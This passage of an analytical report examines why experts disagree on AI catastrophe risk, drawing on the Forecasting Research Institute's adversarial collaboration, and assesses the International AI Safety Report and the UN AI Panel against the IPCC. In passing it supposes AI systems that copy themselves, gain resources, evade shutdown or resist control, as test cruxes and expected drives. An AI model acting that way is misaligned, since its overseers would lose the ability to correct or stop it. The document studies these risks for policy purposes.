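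Field found that answers about control tended to fall into two groups. Respondents who regarded AI as a tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others thought advanced AI would act more like an agent and develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

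The groups also differed in how familiar they were with safety research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with one central concept in safety research correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, of which three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article. Participants' opinions barely changed. But a few minutes of reading is a mild test,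 and a much longer one already existed.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

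Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why in a follow-up study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the worried group.

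The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change their forecasts by happening or not happening, usually by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising ideas into precise questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

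The researchers counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or collapsed to fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said.

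Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This counts against Field's suggestion, although most of these sceptics were forecasters, not machine-learning researchers. The strict definition also explains only part of the gap. The sceptics' median was still 1%, and the other side's 32%, for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

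The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

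These dates reflected different ideas of what counts as a good reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

### How much one answer could settle

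People who put the risk very low should also think it unlikely that they will later raise their estimate much. Someone who puts it at 0.1% cannot consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and one worried participant, who put it at 22.9%. The crux's effect on this pair was the median across the 121 possible pairings.

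If METR found these abilities, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would barely change, widening the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30. If METR did not find them, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts put the chance that METR would find them at about 22%, so on average the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point, or roughly 5%.

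The table shows how each group's median forecast of catastrophe would change after some of the other events. The medians started at 25% for the worried group and 0.10% for the sceptics.

| If this happens by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 0.10% |
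| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Experts whom the worried group chooses accept a solution in principle to alignment | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 0.10% |

In the first row, the worried group's median does not change because its members disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be relieved that testers had caught the problem in time.

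For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would revise their views if superforecasters became more worried, but not at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. A change of mind among alignment researchers would, on average, widen the gap between the groups more than any other event the study asked about.

The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so these results do not show how far apart experts are in general. The researchers also did not ask them how they would react to several events together, and a series of alarming discoveries might move the sceptics much more than a single one would. Scientists in other fields also change their minds slowly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had tried adversarial collaboration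 reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Even so, the study is discouraging for any panel that hopes to get experts to agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because more evidence about current systems would probably leave most of their disagreement unresolved. A panel could more realistically get both sides to agree in advance on which test results would be alarming, and then report whether anyone has observed them. It would also need members whom each side already trusts. Cash and colleagues argue that a panel's credibility depends partly on who takes part, and the two sides would look for different members.

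### What to do with a small probability

People can agree on a forecast and still disagree about how much it matters. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that a tenth of them die means 8 million expected deaths. Some people would spend heavily to avoid that, while others would put little weight on a number based only on judgement. No experiment can show that the second group is wrong.

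Several of the sceptics still took small risks seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Many risk-management frameworks would call for action only at a higher probability. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The median LEAP expert's estimate for 2030 is well below 10%, even if progress is rapid.

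A single percentage may also be the wrong way to express what experts know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. The two figures differ because you don't know which sides have stars, and rolling the die fairly doesn't change that.

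Experts on AI risk may disagree partly because they count different possibilities. Sceptics who want real-world demonstrations come close to counting only the dangers already observed, while worried experts also count those that nobody has ruled out. A panel could publish an estimate on each basis, much as the IPCC gave a likely range for sea level rise in 2021 and separately described a higher rise that it could not exclude.

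### Climate scientists had a narrower dispute

In 1979, Charney's group estimated that doubling atmospheric CO2 would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range whose top was three times its bottom. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk were much further apart, with the worried group's final median estimate more than 160 times the sceptics'.

That comparison is unfair to AI experts, because Charney's group had an easier question. The group estimated how the climate would respond to a fixed doubling of carbon dioxide, and did not have to predict how much coal people would burn or how well they would adapt. A forecast of AI catastrophe has to account for the speed of progress, the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist and the response of governments. If someone had asked climate scientists in 1979 for the chance that warming would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, their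 answers might also have differed enormously. LEAP's questions about slow and rapid progress are closer to Charney's method, because they fix the speed of progress in advance.

A more important difference is that the climate scientists agreed on the physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and could argue about particular processes within their models. They also had a common test, since the warming would eventually show up in temperature records. By 1995 the IPCC could report a discernible human influence on the climate, although Charney's range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause did not narrow until much later.

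AI research might follow a similar course. Experiments could establish that some systems resist shutdown, for example, while experts still disagreed about whether this would lead to disaster. But AI experts have no equivalent of the physics that climate scientists share to predict whether one would lead to the other. The adversarial collaboration suggests that they also disagree about how much weight to give theory when direct evidence is missing.

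### Whether 2026 brought experts closer

AI progress has quickly outpaced some forecasts. In the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The best evidence that views have moved closer comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. They rated how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a scale where a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7 and a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between the groups roughly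 halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Most individuals changed their answers little, and 74% stayed within one point of their first rating.

This question was about how much AI will matter, and a technology can matter enormously without killing anyone. So progress in capabilities may do little to change views about extinction. In 2023 the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.10% to only 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems.

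A better test would be to ask superforecasters the 2022 extinction question again. Their median answer was 0.38%, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said a rise to 5% would make them about ten times as worried. Superforecasters have recently changed their view of AI's importance, which makes such a rise somewhat more plausible, but they could have concluded instead that AI will be as important as electricity and no more likely to end humanity.

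## How do the AI panels modelled on the IPCC work?

Two international groups of experts now assess AI for governments, in a field where well-informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The other is the UN AI Panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Both review existing research, as the IPCC does, but unlike the IPCC, neither needs governments to approve the result.

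### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared body of evidence on the most capable AI systems. Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead a report on them. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, describes the report as inspired by the IPCC's reports.

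More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

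A government's nominee can point out a mistake but, unlike a delegate at an IPCC approval session, cannot hold up a sentence until the authors weaken it. In return, governments make no commitments, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it.

The contributors hold a wide range of opinions about AI. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations adapt, belonged to the writing group, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote "AI 2027", reviewed a draft informally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also sent reviewers. Readers on either side of the dispute over AI risk can find a contributor they trust, although listing someone as a reviewer does not mean that the writers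 took their advice.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" came out later that year, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risks, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The secretariat is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

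Bengio narrowed the second full edition, published in February 2026, to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. His reasons were that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the UN AI Panel instead of duplicating it. The new edition also used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a better idea of the range of possible outcomes.

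It is unclear whether there will be a third edition. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a newsletter article on Bengio's appointments, gives 31 March 2026 as the end of his last documented term as chair and identifies no renewal. The IPCC, by contrast, continues until its members decide otherwise. The AI report series depends on one government's commission and largely on one scientist, so it is not yet a standing consensus institution, even if its reports are good.

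### The UN AI Panel

The UN's panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, drawn from existing research, and they may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula close to the IPCC's.

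More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats. The Secretary-General chose the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the first panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

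Governments can question the panel but cannot edit its work, and the UN states that its own officials do not review or approve the findings either. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views. They also present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution created.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that first meeting. The panel writes that its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. It also lists possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules. The panel issued a brief in September. The next annual report is due in time for the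 second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

The panel's wide remit helps it address countries that have no frontier AI companies. For example, the preliminary report describes an error in medical translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region may learn more from that example than from a chapter on loss of control. But 40 people working for four months on seven areas can't examine any of them as deeply as a team that covers only frontier risks.

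The resolution limits the UN's panel to "the non-military domain", and the members interpret this as also excluding the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The limit probably made the resolution easier to adopt, and armed forces would have shared little information anyway. But it also prevents the panel from assessing the uses of AI that rival states have most reason to fear from each other. If a shared scientific account is most useful for agreements between rivals, the panel is not allowed to discuss some of the cases where it would help most.

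### How the panels compare with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Its 195 member governments | The UK government, after the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | Volunteer scientists, chosen from nominees | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 appointed experts, with drafting help from UN University staff |
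| Who approves it | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair has final responsibility | The panel itself |
| How often | Main reports every five to eight years | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, with two updates between them | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| How it shows doubt and disagreement | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | Evidence gaps, scenarios and forecasts | "Broad consensus" and a list of evidence gaps |
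| Access to data | Published research, much of it based on open measurements | Existing research, plus comments from companies | Existing research, with no power to demand company data |

All three bodies review existing research instead of doing their own. Climate scientists can download the measurements behind the studies they assess, but AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models. Even a careful and fair review by an AI panel may therefore be based on an incomplete record.

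In some ways the AI panels resemble the IPCC less than its failed predecessor, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, set up in 1986. Like them, it was a small group of experts whose findings no government had to accept. Agrawala blamed its failure on having no budget, no defined list of questions and no duty to report to governments. The UN AI Panel has a duty to report, and governments have agreed to hear from it every year. But its questions cover almost every effect AI could have, and its money comes from voluntary donations.

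A panel can influence policy without governments approving its reports. Governments received the ozone panels' reports without editing them, and repeatedly tightened the limits on CFCs. But those panels advised parties to a treaty that already required regular reviews. The AI panels have no such treaty, so a government can ignore a finding it dislikes.

Governments can also control a panel by writing its rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, compares the new body with the climate and biodiversity panels. In those panels, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. For the AI panel, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead.

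This vagueness lets the members work quickly, but it leaves others to settle questions that governments had avoided. Oweke writes, for example, that states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. But that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

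### How quickly a yearly report goes out of date

METR estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold between one annual report and the next. By contrast, carbon dioxide has lately risen by about 2.5 ppm a year, which over a seven-year IPCC cycle adds roughly 4% to a level of about 432 ppm.

The comparison concerns only how long a description of the present stays accurate. An IPCC author can use a two-year-old figure for carbon dioxide and be wrong by about 1%, whereas an AI panel that used a two-year-old time horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 100. A horizon ten times as long does not make AI ten times as dangerous, and 4% more carbon dioxide can still do great harm.

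The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) stated in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This appears to correspond to METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 80% reliability. On 8 May, METR put that horizon at just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within about three months, the report's figure was about a sixth of METR's latest, partly because the report had to stop taking new evidence before publication.

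The UN AI Panel worked faster, but at METR's latest rate the time horizon would still have roughly doubled between the panel's first meeting and its report. The members cited a study that put the doubling time at four to seven months, which implies growth of 3.3 to 8 times a year. METR's latest figure, published in November, is 3.6 months, just below that range. If that rate holds, the horizon will be about seven times as long when the panel reports again in May 2027 as it was at the first report ten months earlier.

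Briefs and updates can shorten these gaps, but the Key Updates of 2025 came nine and ten months after the first full edition, so governments had only the January text for most of that year. A panel that updated its figures every six months would still face roughly threefold growth between versions. Three or four updates a year would keep the numbers reasonably current but leave reviewers little time to check anything.

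Other findings in the two reports go out of date much more slowly. The UN AI Panel states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. These shares are unlikely to be reversed within a year because data centres take so long to build. The finding that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI can also stand until somebody invents one. The panels would lose little by leaving the newest capability scores to METR and Epoch AI and writing instead about what the trends might mean and which problems remain unsolved.

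### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The UN AI Panel describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This spared the panel the IPCC's long negotiations over single words, but it also makes it hard to know how many members agree with a particular sentence.

The summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20% could both accept that wording. The IPCC introduced its fixed terms to prevent this kind of ambiguity. Neither AI report mentions a comparable scale in its account of its process.

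The panel is more precise about what nobody knows. It states that scientists cannot yet tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies. It also finds that we poorly understand how much AI could help non-state groups cause a pandemic, and that there is little evidence on whether AI rules work. These admissions are useful because they give ministers a reason to question confident forecasts on these subjects.

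But the panel's list of missing research does not show where its members disagree. If some members expect AI agents to escape control and others do not, readers cannot learn that from the list, or find out what each group would accept as proof. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), an article by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, also criticises the panel for smoothing over disagreement.

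On the day the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. The preliminary report's account of the process gives the number of meetings but doesn't explain how the members settled their disputes. They had less than four months to write a first report, so they may have had little time to agree on rules. The 2027 report will be a better test of whether they have done so.

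### The American refusals

The General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 members voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

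The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection does not fit its mandate. The objection is stronger against the process around the panel. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. A government that opposes any UN role in AI could reasonably expect a widely accepted scientific report to strengthen that process.

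Other countries wanted different things from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for frameworks that give poorer countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat building AI capacity as a core issue. The European Union's speaker emphasised scientific excellence and independence. Cash and colleagues define a legitimate process partly as one that takes each user's concerns into account, and these users' concerns differ. A report that spends many pages on access to AI will seem fairer to officials in Nairobi but may seem irrelevant to officials in Washington.

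The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries nominated experts for the first edition. Bengio and colleagues list 29 for the second, and the United States is not among them. The writing team still included people from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the largest American AI developers reviewed the draft. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, also sit on the UN AI Panel in a personal capacity.

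These refusals have less formal effect than the American withdrawal from the IPCC, because no government has approved the wording of either AI report. They could do more practical harm, because the companies that hold much of the missing evidence are American, and a government that rejects the panels is unlikely to press those companies to share it.

### Whose interests the experts might serve

Ukraine abstained from the vote because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said that, on the available information, this person had close links with Russian institutions and held a management post at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. The other members come from varied backgrounds, including industry. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) identifies Joëlle Barral as a senior research director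 at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

The resolution does not bar people with conflicts of interest, but candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep the information up to date. Kahl writes that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on precautions where necessary, such as a member stepping aside from a subject. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

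Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has not published the declarations its members made to the UN. The preliminary report's summary, for instance, uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI's benefits. AlphaFold would belong in almost any such list, and nothing suggests that Barral put it there. But a suspicious reader cannot look up what she declared or whether she worked on that passage, so the secrecy harms the panel even if its members have done nothing wrong.

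The panel's disclosure of its donors is also disputed. The preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts they gave, as Tucker and colleagues point out. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and it is debatable whether a list of names meets that requirement.

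In September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it had assessed. The UN's standing position is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial.

An acknowledged conflict is a reason to examine the work more closely, but it does not show that a donor changed a finding. The direction of any influence is also unclear. Someone who has invested in an AI company might want the panel to play down its risks, while a donor who also funds safety research might want it to emphasise them. The panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of each donation, the members' declarations and a record of who recused themselves from what. The IPCC has also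 had to tighten its rules in response to suspicion, which has slowed its work somewhat.

Kahl complains that each institution involved with Bengio checks its own decision, but nobody is shown to have checked how his several roles fit together. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 non-competitive contract for Mila to employ researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report. The UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on AI safety, has named Bengio to its advisory board and awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit organisation that he founded. The government says that the board has no role in choosing which projects receive money, and Kahl does not accuse Bengio of anything.

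When the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel's report agree, a government should not count this as two independent opinions. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the former and members of the latter. The UN AI Panel also cites the International AI Safety Report as a source, including for the evidence dilemma, the problem that governments must act on weak evidence or risk acting too late.

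### Other ways to design a panel

Pouget and Dennis proposed in 2024 that two bodies should share the work. The UN would produce broad reports and closely involve member states, which would give the conclusions political weight. A separate group of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems, where speed and technical depth matter more. They feared that a single organisation producing both would sacrifice the annual report's speed and independence.

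Governments have ended up with a similar two-track system, and Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition partly to fit this division of labour. But member states have less control over the UN's report than Pouget and Dennis intended, so it lacks much of the political weight that was supposed to justify a slower process. The faster track also has no confirmed future. If it ends, the UN AI Panel will have to cover frontier risks along with everything else, which Pouget and Dennis warned against.

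The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, sent the UN a more detailed plan, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), while governments were negotiating the resolution. Under this plan, a central committee of experts would write the annual report, and working groups on particular subjects would report every six months. They could also publish special reports on urgent topics. A working group could release a preliminary draft as soon as its own members had approved it, without waiting for the whole panel.

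This would suit AI well. A group on cyberattacks could publish within weeks of a worrying test result, and specialists in education would not have to form an opinion on it first. But journalists and officials would probably quote the preliminary draft as the UN's view, and a later correction might get less attention. The IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers shows how much damage one badly checked passage can do.

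The Oxford researchers also wanted stricter rules on membership. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of the plan, excludes anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the central committee. Companies would instead have an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Under that rule, Barral and Tadesse could have joined a working group but not the central committee.

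The ozone technology panel offers some support for this compromise. It excluded CFC producers at first but recruited engineers from companies that used the chemicals. AI has fewer neutral experts of that kind. Firms that buy AI systems know how well those systems work in an office, but only the developers know what their unreleased models can do. Banning industry members would protect an AI panel's reputation but make it even more dependent on what companies publish.

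A formal vote could make disagreement easier to see. Suppose 31 of the 40 members accept a finding and nine reject it. A panel that needs unanimity would have to weaken or drop the finding. One that needs a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, could publish it with the count and a short statement of the minority's reasons. A minister would learn much more from this than from the words "broad consensus". Members might find it harder to compromise after voting in public, and opponents of action would certainly quote the nine. But those opponents can already find dissenting experts, and a published count would at least show how many there are.

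Researchers could also seek a consensus without governments, at a conference such as NeurIPS, the largest annual meeting in machine learning. Many of the people who build frontier systems already attend. Its reviewers judge whether each paper is good enough to present, but nobody there decides what the papers show together. Organisers could add surveys or debates on disputed questions. Other researchers might find the results credible, but a foreign ministry would have little reason to regard them as legitimate, because attendees are self-selected and many work for the companies concerned.

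Tying a panel to a treaty would address the problem of data most directly. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require developers to pass audits before training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A panel serving such a treaty could receive the auditors' findings and advise governments on when to change the threshold. AI companies would also have a motive to lend the panel their experts, as other companies did once the Montreal Protocol forced them to replace CFCs.

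This design works only after governments have agreed to a treaty, so it cannot supply the scientific agreement that some governments may want before they sign. The ozone case suggests a way around this, since the first limits on CFCs were modest and the panels helped governments tighten them later. A first AI treaty might require little more than reporting serious incidents and test results to a scientific panel. Even that would give the panel better evidence than either existing panel has, although the reports would cover most frontier models only if the United States joined.

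Experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling, which Jackson and colleagues describe, also warned about political pressure. Every design is open to it. Governments can press the IPCC's authors in the approval session. They have no such session with the UN AI Panel, but they appoint its members and make up most of its named donors. The resolution also allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms during a review at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. By then the members will have published one preliminary report, one full report and some briefs, all written knowing that the governments they advise may soon decide whether the panel continues.

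## Have the AI panels changed what governments do?

When the General Assembly reviews the UN AI Panel in 2027, governments will want to know whether anyone has used its work. The International AI Safety Report has a longer record, since its interim version came out in May 2024. Evidence of influence might be a citation in a law, a list of dangers that matches a report's, or a leader's use of a panel's findings to explain a decision. As with climate policy, a missing citation proves little, because final legal texts seldom name their sources.

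### Laws and codes of practice

The influence of the AI panels is easiest to trace in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence on AI's risks. Three months later Newsom signed a milder law. Legislators credit the academics in the law's opening findings but do not name the international report.

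The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is binding, so it counts as action, but the international report influenced it only through another group of experts. Californian legislators were willing to act without the report, since they had passed the stricter bill in August 2024, before the first full edition was published. The experts' advice may have mattered more to the governor, who needed a version he could accept.

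The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists many of the same risks as the report, but this is poor evidence that its drafters took the list from the report. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, most of which the report had discussed in January. The code explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Act's preamble already mentioned weapons, hacking and problems of control when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out.

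Bengio is a firmer connection between the report and the code, because while chairing the report he also chaired one of the groups of independent experts who drafted the code. Haas described this kind of influence, in which members of an expert network help write the rules, and a count of citations would miss it. But the report's own effect can't be isolated, because Bengio would presumably have given similar advice if he had never chaired it.

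### Summit declarations and the Geneva dialogue

The first full edition was meant to inform the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and came out less than two weeks before it. About 60 countries signed a declaration at the summit. It does not mention the report, although the signatories did welcome the plan for a UN panel. Britain, which had commissioned the report, refused to sign, as did the United States.

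A year later, Bengio discussed the second edition at the summit in New Delhi with Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, and Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Digital Watch's summary of the 20 February session, *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), reports that Bengio singled out AI agents that work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet, because people have less oversight of them. The governments' declaration consisted of voluntary initiatives and set no limits on such agents.

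The UN AI Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and said the dialogue would begin to turn science into shared action, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Every government received the report that morning, which gave delegates time to quote it at the dialogue but gave ministries hardly enough time to change policy because of it.

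The dialogue was not designed to produce commitments either. Under the panel's founding resolution, governments will try to agree on "common understandings" only at the second dialogue, in 2027. Rebecca Finlay heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safety. Before the meeting, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposed judging Geneva partly by whether it produced a shared commitment to building scientific consensus. Even fully meeting that goal would not require any government to give something up.

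Finlay compares AI rules today to regulating road safety without crash tests or agreed speed limits. She offers aviation as a model, because governments created a UN agency for it in 1944 and accident rates later fell dramatically. But the agency developed most of the common technical standards after governments had signed the convention that created it, so the aviation case does not show that agreement on the science has to come first. The ozone panels likewise did their most useful work after the Montreal Protocol.

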